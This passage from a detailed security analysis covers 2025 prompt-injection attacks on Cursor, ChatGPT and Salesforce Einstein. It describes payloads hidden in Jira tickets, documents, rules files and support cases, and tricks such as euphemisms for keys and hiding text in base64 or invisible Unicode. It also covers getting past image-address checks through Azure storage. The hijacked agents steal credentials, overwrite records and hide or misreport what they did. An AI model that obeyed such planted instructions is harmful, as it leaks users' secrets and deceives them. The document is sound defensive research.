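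Office 365 for IT Pros is more careful, describing the result as something Zenity achieved with a replica. It admits to being instinctively suspicious of security companies' reports, because so many exaggerate to make the company look good, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. Microsoft's response is a good reason to believe that Copilot Studio had a flaw, but it is not evidence of how McKinsey had set up its agent.

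The comment suggests limiting who can build agents and reviewing each one before publication, rather than banning employees from building them. According to the comment, detecting an attack afterwards would be difficult. Microsoft keeps records of what its agents do, but an administrator would have to know what to search for, and a single entry in which an agent sends 500 customer records to an address in Russia would be very hard to find among the ordinary ones. A company that had run an agent like Zenity's before the fix would therefore have had trouble finding out whether anyone had tried this attack on it.

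## A Jira ticket that made Cursor collect a developer's credentials (June to August 2025)

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit a project's files, run commands and open web pages. Unlike the Copilot Studio agent, it acts only when a person asks it to. It works on the developer's computer, which often also holds the keys to the company's cloud services. In June 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity found that a stranger could make Cursor collect such keys by writing to a customer support address. Zenity published her account on August 1, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), and presented the attack at Black Hat the following week.

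### From a support address to the editor

Many software companies track their work in Atlassian's Jira, where every bug or task has its own ticket. Customer complaints usually arrive in a separate support system, such as Zendesk. Companies often link the two, so that a complaint about a bug becomes a Jira ticket without anyone retyping it. An attacker can therefore create a ticket inside such a company by sending an email. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports hundreds of mailboxes that open Jira tickets automatically.

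A developer who has connected Cursor to Jira through an MCP server can ask the agent to handle a ticket. Cursor then retrieves the ticket's text through the server, including whatever the stranger wrote. The developer may not know that the ticket began as an email from outside.

The security company Cato Networks had demonstrated a similar attack on June 19, eight days before Zenity reported its own. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) submitted a malicious ticket through Jira Service Management, the version of Jira that customers can write to directly. When a support engineer used an AI model to process the ticket, the model fetched internal Jira data and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. Simakov's attack went further because Cursor could also read files on the developer's computer.

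### Two tests

In the first ticket, Simakov asked outright for the project's API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to other programs. Cursor refused, noting in its reasoning that it should not search for sensitive data and expose it. Simakov then wrote a ticket that didn't mention keys, attributing the bug to an "apple" somewhere in the project and defining an apple as a long string starting with "eyJ". Many JSON web tokens start this way. Programs present these tokens to prove that they, or their users, have already logged in. Cursor searched the project, found a token and sent it out.

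According to Willison, the ticket hid these instructions in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and presented them as a technical detail of the error. Bug reports often contain such strings, so a person skimming the ticket would have had little reason to examine this one. Cursor decoded it automatically. The instructions also told Cursor to report only that it had found and fixed a timeout, so the developer would have seen a routine answer.

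For the second test, Simakov saved dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service outside the project, in the folder where Amazon's software normally keeps them. She had turned on Cursor's External-File Protection setting. Cursor rejected several tickets before one worked. That ticket called the credentials "waffles" and described the folder, file and key by their first letters instead of naming them. Cursor searched the computer, found the credentials and prepared a web request with both in the address.

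The attack stopped there because Simakov had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval. Zenity's write-up first lists auto-run as enabled for this test, and a caption describes Cursor as sending the credentials, but the text then explains that auto-run was off "out of caution". So the test showed that Cursor would find credentials outside the project and prepare to send them. Zenity inferred that Cursor would have completed the theft with auto-run on, which is reasonable given the first test.

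External-File Protection had not malfunctioned. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, it stops the agent from creating, changing or deleting outside files without approval. It doesn't cover reading them, although a user could easily assume from the name that it does.

Neither test shows how often the attack works. Willison estimates that it works "at least some of the time". An attacker can install Cursor and practice until a ticket works, as Simakov did, so refusals during practice only delay the attack. A refusal on the victim's computer would be worse for the attacker because it would alert the developer to the planted request.

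### What the attack needed

*Pwn the Enterprise* lists as vulnerable "any developer that uses Cursor with the Jira MCP server". This is too broad, because the company must also turn outsiders' messages into Jira tickets, and Cursor must be able to read a secret. Auto-run must be on for the theft to happen without any approval.

Auto-run was not the default. An earlier version of Cursor's *Agent Security* explains that the agent could read files freely but needed approval for each terminal command, each MCP tool call, and actions that risked leaking sensitive data. The attack was one-click for a developer with these settings, who would have approved reading the ticket, which is harmless in itself, and then faced a second prompt for the request carrying the secret.

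Zenity says auto-run is common because "approving every tool call is exhausting", but gives no figures. The zero-click label is fair for developers who used auto-run, even if enabling it was a mistake. They had turned it on earlier to save time on ordinary work, and nothing about the ticket would have prompted them to reconsider.

Simakov had two ways to get the secret out. Cursor could open a page on the attacker's website with the secret in the address, much as earlier attacks had used the address of an image. Cursor could also post the secret as a comment on the Jira ticket, using the same MCP server that had delivered the payload. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the secret can reach the attacker as a reply to the original complaint.

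A company would have to close both routes. In a note on Cato's attack, also titled *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Willison recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might see. This would catch the comment but not Cursor's web request, which doesn't pass through Jira.

A stolen credential can also do damage after the hijack has ended. The attacker can use a real cloud key from another computer, with whatever access it gives, until the company cancels it, which depends on someone noticing the theft.

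### "This is a known issue"

Zenity reported the attack on June 27 to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. On June 30 the Cursor team replied that this was a known issue and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only servers that access trusted content, and to list what the agent may not read in a .cursorignore file. In the reply as Zenity quotes it, the team promised no change to the product. Zenity lists the report's status as "ticket closed".

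The advice to review servers would have helped only a developer who knew how the company's tickets were created. The Jira server in Simakov's tests wasn't malicious; it delivered an outsider's ticket as it would any other. Taken literally, the advice to use only trusted content rules out connecting Cursor to Jira at any company where customers can create tickets. Willison considered that advice hard to follow in general, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

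Snyk, another security company, found a further gap in this advice. It calls the attack a "toxic flow" and in effect applies Willison's three conditions for data theft to individual tools. The Jira server provided only the untrusted content, and Cursor itself could read the files and make the web request.

Snyk Labs admitted that its own free scanner, MCP-Scan, would have missed the attack because it checked only the MCP servers that a user had installed. On August 20 Snyk added an option to include Cursor's built-in tools. The scanner warns about dangerous combinations of tools, but the developer still has to decide which tool to give up. Snyk sells security products for agents, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, but admitting the gap in its own scanner makes its analysis more credible.

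The second piece of advice, using .cursorignore, might have stopped the first test if the token had been in a file that Cursor didn't need. A token written into the program's own code is harder to protect, because hiding the file containing it would also stop Cursor from working on the code there.

It would have been little use in the second test. In *Read files outside the project folder*, a thread on Cursor's forum from early 2026, a staff member said the agent could read files without confirmation "by design". They suggested .cursorignore as a workaround, but added that it works at the project level and "doesn't cover arbitrary system paths". Amazon credentials are stored at one of these paths, in the user's home folder.

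Even inside a project, terminal commands and MCP tools may be able to read the files on the list, according to Cursor's *Ignore files*. A staff member explained in *Documentation feedback*, a forum thread from June 2026, that terminal commands obey the list only when they run inside Cursor's sandbox. Anysphere introduced this restricted environment after Simakov's report.

The reply did not mention auto-run, although requiring approval for the last step would have given the developer a chance to stop both of Simakov's attacks. Zenity advised companies to turn auto-run off by default and, where they allowed it, to limit which commands could run automatically.

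Anysphere treated a different prompt injection problem as an ordinary software flaw. Vulners' *CVE-2025-54135 Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* describes how Cursor versions below 1.3.9 asked for approval before editing certain configuration files but not before creating them. Anysphere could fix this flaw by correcting the inconsistent approval rule. In Simakov's attack, the rules had worked as written, so preventing it meant changing what the agent was allowed to do.

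### Nvidia's attacks on Cursor

At the same Black Hat, Rebecca Lynch and Rich Harang of the chip maker Nvidia presented other ways to hijack Cursor in *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025). They planted instructions in code comments and in rules files, which hold a project's standing instructions for the agent. One rules file appeared to contain a single sentence asking for secure code, but the rest of its text was in invisible Unicode characters.

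In one version, the hidden text contained instructions for Cursor to run an attacker's command before anything else, and to find an excuse that would convince the user to approve it. Approval prompts in general have this problem, because the person deciding often relies on the agent's explanation of why it needs a command, and a hijacked agent can give a false one.

The researchers' most complete attack, described in NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, used a fake open-source project called PyCronos. They first posted a bug report claiming that reproducing the error required running a particular command. The command would download a program that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. A demonstration version of Anthropic's Computer Use agent ran the command, but Cursor detected the attempt to run code from a remote source,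 warned the user and refused.

The researchers then moved the command into the installation script of a fake Python package. They opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, to add the package to the list of software PyCronos needed. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it fetched the proposed version and installed the listed packages to test it. The installation ran the command, which gave the researchers their reverse shell.

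As in Simakov's tests, Cursor refused an obvious attack but carried out a disguised one. This time, though, the pull request worked without asking for anything unusual. Installing the packages a project needs is a normal part of testing, and a careless human reviewer might have done the same. A filter for planted instructions would have found little to flag. The result was also more serious than the theft of a token, because the attacker could do almost anything the developer could on that computer.

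Nvidia's attack, like the fully automatic form of Zenity's, relied on auto-run being on. Cursor's standing instructions made Nvidia's attack easier by telling the agent to "strongly prefer" getting information from pull requests over the version history in the terminal. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project.

According to SC Media, Lynch told the audience that Anysphere had not fixed the problems she reported but had added some optional safeguards. *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* (Witts, 2025) lists these as settings that let business customers disable auto-run and run agents in isolated environments. More broadly, Harang advised designing systems on the assumption that prompt injection will succeed.

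In September, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reported a larger test of 314 payloads on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. The payloads got the assistants to run malicious commands with success rates of up to 84%. These results don't measure the Jira attack, but they suggest that the successes in Las Vegas were not lucky exceptions.

### What Anysphere changed

Anysphere has since rebuilt how Cursor decides when to ask for approval. Version 2.0 introduced a sandbox for terminal commands, at first only for individual subscribers on Macs. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the operating system stopped sandboxed commands from using the network or writing outside the project and a temporary folder. They could run without approval because they could do less harm, but they could still read the rest of the disk, except for files listed in .cursorignore. By February 2026 Cursor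 had sandboxes for Linux and Windows too.

In May 2026 Anysphere made a mode called Auto-review the recommended default. It immediately runs any call on the user's allowlist of approved actions. Other terminal commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits. Everything else goes to a classifier, a small language model that allows or blocks the call. According to Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, the classifier judges whether the call is safe and how well it matches what the user wanted. If it blocks a call, the agent can try another approach or ask the user for approval.

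Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about the default. The current version of *Agent Security* still says that each MCP call needs individual approval, but *Run Modes* lists MCP calls among those that Auto-review can allow without user approval. New users can no longer choose the "Ask Every Time" setting, but they can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist mode and leaving the list empty.

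If a developer using Auto-review asked Cursor to handle Simakov's first ticket, the sandbox would not block either of her ways of sending the credentials out, because it covers only terminal commands. Opening a web page is a Fetch call, and posting a Jira comment is an MCP call. Both would go to the classifier unless the developer had already allowlisted them.

The classifier has a reasonable chance of catching the web request, since an unfamiliar address with a login token in it has little to do with fixing a bug. The comment is harder to judge because commenting on a ticket is a normal part of handling it, so the classifier would have to recognise the token in the text. Cursor's documentation says the classifier can make mistakes but gives no error rate. *Agent Security* calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

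If the agent tried to send the token with a terminal command instead, the sandbox would block most destinations. But by default it allows many sites that developers commonly need, including github.com and googleapis.com. Attackers can have accounts with these services too, and EchoLeak had already shown how data can escape through an approved domain.

On October 1, 2026, fifteen months after Simakov's report, Cursor made the change most relevant to her second test. It added a read-access setting called Workspace, which requires the developer's approval before the agent reads a file outside the project. The prompt shows the file's full path, so a developer who had asked about a customer's bug would see that Cursor was trying to open their Amazon credentials. Searches skip files outside the project. Companies on the Enterprise plan can impose the setting on all their developers.

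The Workspace setting is optional, and by default Cursor still reads files outside the project without asking. The setting wouldn't have protected the token in the first test, which was inside the project. It also doesn't apply in Run Everything, a mode Cursor still offers for users who want no prompts. That mode runs without the sandbox or the classifier, so a developer who chooses it is about as exposed to a malicious ticket as one who used auto-run in 2025.

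## A shared document that made ChatGPT search Google Drive (August 2025)

Instructions hidden in a document made ChatGPT find a victim's API keys in a connected Google Drive and send them to Zenity's researchers. Unlike Cursor, ChatGPT in a browser tab cannot run commands on the user's computer. The attack used only two everyday features, searching Google Drive and showing a picture in an answer.

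### From a summary to a search

In Sharbat's account on Zenity's research blog, the victim has connected ChatGPT to Google Drive and uploads a document from someone else. The document looks normal but contains a payload in white letters one pixel high, which a reader would not notice. ChatGPT works from the document's text regardless of its size or colour, so the payload reaches the model when the victim asks for a summary.

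Sharbat began the payload with lines that imitated end-of-document markers, so that the text after them would seem to come from outside the file. Sharbat then wrote, in the user's voice, that there had been a mistake and no summary was needed after all. Ye and colleagues later measured how well this kind of imitation works.

Next came a story about the supposed user, a developer who had to finish a new feature by the end of the day, needed API keys that were somewhere in the Drive, and had a team waiting. Zenity included the story because ChatGPT is reluctant to search for sensitive information. Simakov had avoided the same reluctance in Cursor by calling the keys apples, while Sharbat called them keys and supplied a respectable reason for finding them.

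If the model acts on the story, it calls its file search tool and receives matching Drive files that the user is allowed to open. It then writes an answer with the keys in the address of an image, as Sharbat had asked. The image is supposedly a placeholder for the project's documentation. As soon as the answer appears on the victim's screen, the browser requests the image from that address, and anyone who can see the requests can read the keys. The victim doesn't have to click on anything or approve the search.

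Sharbat added two smaller instructions to keep the theft working and hidden. The first forbade the model to put the address in a code block, where it would have appeared as plain text and no picture would have loaded. The second told the model not to mention the search or the supposed mix-up, and to finish by saying that it was glad to help. A victim who had asked for a summary would therefore get only a picture and that closing line. Some users would wonder about such a strange reply, but the keys would already have been sent. For the version shown at Black Hat, the researchers used a transparent pixel, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, so the victim would not have seen the picture.

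A web address can hold only so much text. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* notes that the attack could take small amounts of data but not whole documents. It could still steal an API key, which is a short string and may give access to an entire database.

Zenity doesn't report how often the payload worked. Its account describes one attempt that failed, for reasons unrelated to the model's caution, and one that succeeded.

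### The check on image addresses

Sharbat first pointed the image at Beeceptor, a service that imitates web servers for testing. The image did not appear, and Beeceptor received no keys.

The obstacle was a check called url_safe, which OpenAI had introduced in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger reported the image leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that Microsoft had dealt with the same leak in Bing Chat by setting a browser rule that generally prevented images from loading. OpenAI instead checked each image's address. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's software in the browser sent the address to an OpenAI service and loaded the image only if the service classified it as safe. This check was separate from the model's decision to follow the payload, so a story about a deadline could not influence the check.

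OpenAI had not explained what made an address safe, but Bargury thought he knew. In Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, written in the weeks before Black Hat, he described the check as ensuring that the user had explicitly provided the address and the model had not generated it. A check that enforced this would have stopped the attack, because the model has to generate any address that contains newly stolen keys. Bargury added the caveat "Until someone finds a bypass", and Sharbat's account describes one.

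Sharbat stored a picture in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's cloud file storage service, and had ChatGPT use the picture's address with the keys added at the end. The check allowed the address. Web addresses often carry extra data at the end, and here it did not change the picture that came back. But Azure can log every request for a stored file, including the added data, and as the customer renting the storage, Sharbat could read the log.

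The check evidently gave too much weight to the domain, the part of the address that shows whose servers will answer. Microsoft is reputable, but anyone can rent space on its storage domain and see the requests sent to that space. EchoLeak had also relied on a trusted domain, but only to forward the request. Sharbat did not need to forward it because the attacker's picture was already on the trusted domain.

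Rehberger had found the same gap and reported it to OpenAI, along with a few others, in October 2024, months before the talk in Las Vegas. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, such a bypass requires a site that the check accepts, a way to include data in a request to that site, and a way to see what the site received. Rehberger had found two domains that met these conditions, Microsoft's and apache.org, and was surprised in 2025 to discover that some of the reported bypasses still worked. Zenity credits Rehberger with the idea of leaking data through images but presents the Azure bypass as its own find, and may not have known of his report.

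Rehberger's recommendations to OpenAI included publishing the list of accepted domains and letting business customers manage it. A company that didn't need pictures from Azure could then have removed the domain. At the time, administrators had no way of knowing that ChatGPT accepted it.

### An uploaded file or a shared one

Sharbat's written account and the claims made at the conference differ on how the document reaches ChatGPT. In the written account, the victim has to receive the attacker's file, upload it and ask a question about it. Zenity argues that people do this constantly, which seems right. People receive reports, contracts and job applications from strangers every day, and summarising long documents is an obvious use of ChatGPT.

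Zenity also considers a dishonest employee, who could add a payload to every document they can access, or send colleagues long, trustworthy-looking files that they would be tempted to ask ChatGPT to summarise. The employee could then gain access to files that only those colleagues can open.

Zenity calls this version "0click". The label is defensible by the test in *Pwn the Enterprise*, which is whether the victim has to do anything ill-advised. Someone taught not to trust unexpected attachments might even think it safer to give the file to ChatGPT than to open it. But the victim still chooses the file, so a cautious user could decline to give it to ChatGPT. In this respect, the written version does not improve on Rehberger's 2023 plugin attack.

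At the conference, Zenity also claimed that an attacker who knew the victim's email address could share a document with that address, and the document would become available in the victim's Drive without the victim accepting or opening it. The attacker would therefore not need to persuade anyone to upload it.

Press accounts disagree on what triggers the instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, they take effect when the victim tells ChatGPT to process the malicious file. The Decoder reports that a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of the last meeting with "Sam", could be enough. ChatGPT would search the Drive for something relevant, find the planted document and read the payload.

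If SecurityWeek is right, the victim has to notice an unfamiliar file and take an interest in it, so the shared version is only slightly easier for the attacker than the uploaded one. In The Decoder's account, the victim never has to know the file exists. The attacker then has to write a document that ChatGPT will pick out when the victim asks a likely question, as Aim did with Copilot in EchoLeak. The Decoder's version fits better with Bargury's insistence that the user could do nothing to prevent the attack, but neither outlet describes the search in enough detail to show which is right.

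On either account, the attack starts only when the victim asks ChatGPT for something. Zenity nevertheless advertised it on its website as working "all without user input". The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that it worked without the user "clicking a link, opening a file, or performing any deliberate action". It is fair to say that the victim didn't have to open the shared document, but asking ChatGPT a question is a deliberate action, although an innocent one. The abstract of the talk, Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), described attacks with "no human-in-the-loop", which was true of the Copilot Studio agent but not of ChatGPT.

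*Pwn the Enterprise* states that a layperson has no way to protect themselves, although it lists only people using the Google Drive connector as vulnerable, and they could have disconnected it. That would have meant giving up the feature to guard against a danger they had probably never heard of. For those who kept the connector, the shared document gave no obvious warning, and avoiding strangers' attachments would not have helped.

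### Planted memories

The theft of the keys was limited to one conversation, but Zenity's other two ChatGPT demonstrations, which *Pwn the Enterprise* lists as videos, used the assistant's long-term memory to influence later conversations. Because memories carry over, an entry planted by an attacker can affect answers on subjects unrelated to the original document. Rehberger had planted memories through a Google Doc in 2024, and Zenity showed what an attacker might do with them.

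In one video, the victim asks for a snippet of code, and ChatGPT recommends a malicious library because of a planted memory. A library is a package of ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing their own, and installing a malicious one can put the attacker's program on the developer's computer. Cursor had installed Nvidia's fake package by itself, but ChatGPT could only recommend the library, so the developer would have to install it.

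In the other video, ChatGPT persuades the user to do something foolish, which the written description gives as "by twitter", presumably a typo for "buy Twitter". The example is a joke, but Bargury warns in the summary that an attacker could steer someone into a bad business or personal decision.

*Pwn the Enterprise* labels the whole ChatGPT attack "0click". The label fits the planting of the memory, which happens during an ordinary request. But the harm comes only when the victim later installs the library or follows the advice, so by the same document's definitions the memory demonstrations end as one-click attacks. Zenity used both labels for ChatGPT elsewhere. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists a companion article by Dmitry Lozovoy, *Minimum Clicks, Maximum Leaks*, with "0Click and 1Click Attacks" in its subtitle.

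But few developers would be in a good position to reject the recommendation. It could come days after ChatGPT had read the document, in reply to the developer's own question, from an assistant that had given good advice before. Deleting the document might not help either, because the memory is stored separately.

Bargury's essay, published by Zenity Labs before the conference, includes a conversation in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, refused to save a malicious memory from a Google Drive document. He gave this as an example of a soft boundary, a defence that depends on the model's judgement and works only some of the time. The videos show that some other attempts succeeded, but not how many attempts it took.

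The user may also have seen a sign of this. When Rehberger examined the feature in 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" whenever it saved something, and the user could click the notice to read the new entry, according to Embrace The Red. A user who saw that notice after asking for a meeting summary would have had good reason to check the entry.

### "Full account takeover"

In the ChatGPT attack, the attacker could only write instructions in advance, wait for ChatGPT to read them, and collect whatever it put into the image's address. The attacker had no password and could not browse the account. Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) nevertheless reported that the flaws allowed "full account takeover" and that hackers could seize control of user accounts. In security, account takeover normally means that an attacker can log in as the victim,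 and perhaps change the password and lock the victim out, which Zenity's published accounts of the attack do not show.

Zenity is partly to blame for the exaggeration. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury wrote that an attacker would have "full control" of the victim's ChatGPT in current and later conversations. Zenity's website described hijacking "ChatGPT sessions". On the web, session hijacking usually means stealing the token that keeps a user logged in, which gives the thief use of the account. Zenity meant that it had hijacked conversations, a difference that a reporter in a hurry could easily have missed.

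Zenity showed ChatGPT searching Google Drive for keys and sending them out. It adds that an attacker could target GitHub, SharePoint, OneDrive and any other connected service in the same way. This is a sensible inference, since neither the hidden text nor the image depends on Drive, but the written account demonstrates only the theft from Drive.

In an August 7 post reproduced in the grugq's security newsletter (2025), Bargury also claimed that the researchers could take a user's "chat history". None of the three ChatGPT videos described in *Pwn the Enterprise* is about this, but Rehberger's work makes the claim credible. While studying how ChatGPT remembered earlier chats, he found that the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message, included recent chat content, the user's stored memories and other notes about the user.

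A hijacked ChatGPT therefore didn't need to search for this material. In Rehberger's demonstration, a payload made it send the section on recent conversations to an Azure storage account. Embrace The Red shows the payload arriving through both a PDF and web browsing. The attack could reach only what ChatGPT had loaded into the prompt, not the full archive available to someone logged in to the account. But it didn't require a connector, so people who had never linked their Drive were also exposed.

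The same post by Bargury adds "future conversations" to the list. The memory videos show that a planted entry could change what ChatGPT later told its user, but *Pwn the Enterprise* does not describe a demonstration that copied those later conversations to the attacker. Rehberger had copied such conversations in 2024 in versions of the app that lacked the address check, and the same method might have worked in versions that had the check before OpenAI closed the Azure route. There is also no ChatGPT demonstration of a payload copying itself through a company's documents, a possibility that the conference abstract raised for AI assistants in general.

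The attack is still serious, because losing the key to a customer database could be much worse for a company than losing control of one employee's chatbot account.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI paid Zenity a bounty of $1,111. Microsoft had paid $8,000 for the Copilot Studio attack, but each company sets its own scale, so the amounts are a poor guide to which flaw was worse. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the ChatGPT attack as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", the same careful wording it uses for Copilot Studio. It doesn't date Zenity's report or the fix.

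The Decoder wrote that OpenAI heard about the attack early and patched it quickly. That may be true of Zenity's report, but Rehberger had already told OpenAI about the weakness, reporting the image leak in April 2023 and the Azure bypass in October 2024. Before publishing in 2025, he asked OpenAI several times over a month whether it had fixed the problem and received no update.

SecurityWeek printed statements from Google and Salesforce about their own products, but it relied on Zenity's word that ChatGPT had been patched. According to a post on Embrace The Red, OpenAI tightened the address check around August 2025, which stopped bypasses that Rehberger had demonstrated. The post doesn't mention Zenity, but it indirectly supports the claim of a patch, because Rehberger's attack through Azure used the same route as Sharbat's and a change that stopped one should have stopped the other.

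OpenAI explained the stricter rule the following January in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The rule relies on a crawler, a program that records public web pages and has no access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT loads an address by itself, the software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's records. If it is there, ChatGPT can load it. If not, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. As Rehberger understands it, addresses typed by the user also count as safe.

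This rule directly addresses Sharbat's trick. The crawler might well have recorded the picture's Azure address, but it could not have recorded that address with a particular victim's keys on the end, so it no longer matters who owns the domain.

OpenAI says it abandoned lists of trusted sites for different reasons. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and OpenAI worried that strict lists would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The Azure bypass is a stronger argument against such lists than the redirects, because Sharbat's request went to the trusted site and stayed there. A check that followed every redirect would still have approved it.

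The stricter check is a better fix than blocking Zenity's payload. An attacker can reword a payload until the model accepts it, as Simakov did with Cursor, but rewording doesn't affect whether an address is in the crawler's records. Rehberger calls the change a significant improvement, though not a complete solution. An attacker could still prepare a public page for each letter and digit and have ChatGPT spell out a secret by opening them in turn. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) reported further ways to extract private data that November. OpenAI's developers also have to include the check in each new product, and in 2024 they had left it out of the Mac and phone apps.

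OpenAI says the check guards only against data leaking through an address. It doesn't prevent the hijack, so a planted document could still make ChatGPT search a user's Drive for keys, even if the check then kept the keys from leaking. It also doesn't protect against the planted memories, because ChatGPT can recommend a malicious library without sending any data out. For those demonstrations, the only evidence of a fix is Bargury's statement that the injection Zenity used had stopped working.

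## Support cases that made Salesforce Einstein overwrite customer contacts (August 2025)

Einstein is an AI assistant that works inside Salesforce's customer database, or customer relationship management (CRM) system. Salesforce tried to stop planted instructions by not giving the model the records that Einstein looked up, whereas OpenAI's check on image addresses ran only after ChatGPT had read the payload. Zenity's researchers got past Salesforce's defence with four support requests that anyone on the internet could have submitted. After an employee asked two routine questions, Einstein changed the email addresses of the company's customer contacts to one the researchers had chosen.

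### Results that the model did not read

Zenity Labs' *Inside Salesforce Einstein* explains how Einstein handles a request. A supervising model passes the request to one of several sub-agents. Each sub-agent covers one kind of task and has its own instructions and tools, which Salesforce calls actions. The sub-agent decides which actions to call and in what order. For questions about customers, it often calls Query Records, which turns the request into a database search and returns the matching records as structured text.

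Einstein passed the records to a fixed piece of web-page code, which displayed them as a list, whereas most agents would have sent them back to the model. If an employee asked for the open support cases, the model chose the search but did not read the results before the employee saw them. This made Einstein less useful, because an employee who asked which case was most urgent would presumably have got a list to read through rather than a comparison of the cases.

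Bargury's essay of July 19, 2025 used this design as an example of a hard boundary, a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. He wrote that an attacker "CANNOT inject instructions through CRM results", but added, as he did for OpenAI's address check, that someone might find a bypass. His own team had already found one and reported it to Salesforce at least two months before the essay.

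In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, an article for the trade news site Salesforce Ben, Morgan instead describes the defence as a guardrail that makes the model treat tool results as data, not instructions. That would be a weaker defence, since it would depend on the model's judgement. Zenity's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and comes from people who tested the product.

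Salesforce also restricted Einstein to retrieving records that the employee was allowed to see, and used a set of filters called the trust layer to check for malicious input, including prompt injection. The filters evidently did not stop Zenity's four cases.

### The follow-up question

Salesforce's software hid the records from the model for only one turn. In Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines*, Sharbat describes noticing that Einstein could answer follow-up questions about the records it had just displayed. The records had therefore stayed in the conversation, and the model read them along with the employee's next message. Google's 2023 restriction on Gemini had also lapsed after one turn, and Sharbat credits Rehberger's delayed tool invocation as the inspiration for the attack.

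Sharbat first ran a harmless test. He created a support case whose subject line told Einstein that the user's name was Tom. When he asked Einstein for the open cases and then for the user's name, it answered "Tom".

Sharbat next planted a case with the names of two false accounts and an instruction to give those names, without calling any action, to anyone who asked which accounts were available. Einstein normally searches the database to answer that question. With the planted case in the conversation, it skipped the search and gave the false names.

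Zenity uses the term "prompt mine" for this kind of payload, a set of instructions in a database record. The instructions enter the conversation when a search returns the record, and they take effect when the employee later asks a question that the attacker chose. Sharbat found that this could happen five turns after the search.

### Four subject lines

To plant a mine, an outsider must be able to write to a company's database. Salesforce has two customer support features that allow this. Email-to-Case turns each message sent to a support address into a case, the record of a customer's request. Web-to-Case does the same for website forms. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that the researchers used specialised Google searches to find hundreds of these forms.

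Sharbat blames companies for forgetting to put a login on these forms. A login would keep out strangers, but also customers who need help and have no account. A support mailbox can't require one at all. Both features exist largely so that anyone can write in, as does Web-to-Lead, a similar form for sales enquiries. Another team used Web-to-Lead to attack Salesforce's agents in September 2025. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) described that attack as a classic case of his lethal trifecta.

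The next obstacle was the lack of space for instructions. Query Records did not return a case's description field, so the only text in the results that an outsider could write freely was the subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. Sharbat regards this constraint as an accident of the platform, not a security measure. The subject line could hold a false name, but not instructions to find and change every contact in a database.

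Sharbat spread the instructions over four cases. Each subject line began with a string of brackets and other symbols, which helped link the cases and set them apart from the surrounding data. One case presented the others as rules under a new company policy that the user expected Einstein to follow. Two more described "the first case" as being about changing every contact's email address. They contained instructions for Einstein to look up the contacts' identification numbers and use them to call the update action repeatedly. The remaining case instructed Einstein to do what the first case required, instead of describing it, if a user asked about it.

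An attacker submits these four cases through a company's web form. When an employee asks Einstein for the open cases, the search returns the attacker's cases along with genuine ones, but Einstein displays only the first three records. In Zenity's demonstration, the planted cases were further down the results, so the employee saw three ordinary complaints, but all the results became part of the conversation.

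The employee then asks what the first case is about, meaning the complaint at the top of the list. The model reads the whole conversation, including four subject lines that give "the first case" another meaning. It searches for the contacts and starts overwriting their addresses. Einstein doesn't ask for approval, and the data has changed before the employee could notice anything. This may be what Bargury meant when he told the Black Hat audience, according to SC Media, that the attack on Einstein succeeded "just by changing the topic".

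The attack was much harder to notice because Einstein kept more records in the conversation than it displayed. If Salesforce's software had added only the displayed records, an attacker would have had to get the planted cases into the top three, where the employee could see them. Anyone who opened the cases in Salesforce's ordinary case list would presumably still have seen four very odd subject lines, so a support team that read new cases promptly might have found them before they took effect.

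The Decoder describes the trigger as one routine question, such as "What are my latest cases?" Zenity Labs' account of two questions is more reliable, because the attack could not have worked until the employee asked the second question and a model read the planted text.

Sharbat's article doesn't explain how Einstein orders its results, which would affect whether an attacker could count on staying out of the top three. It also doesn't give a success rate or the number of contacts changed. Changing a few test records is much easier than changing 50,000, since Einstein has to make the calls one after another in a single conversation.

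### From changed addresses to intercepted mail

In the written account, Einstein gives every contact the same new address. An attacker who did this would receive the company's emails to its customers but could not easily forward them, because the original addresses would be gone from the records. Customers would stop hearing from the company, and some would soon complain. Sharbat's title accordingly calls the result "data corruption".

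In the more careful version that Bargury showed in Las Vegas, Einstein replaced customers' email addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled, according to The Decoder. Each new address contained the original as a coded alias, so the attacker could tell whom a message was meant for.

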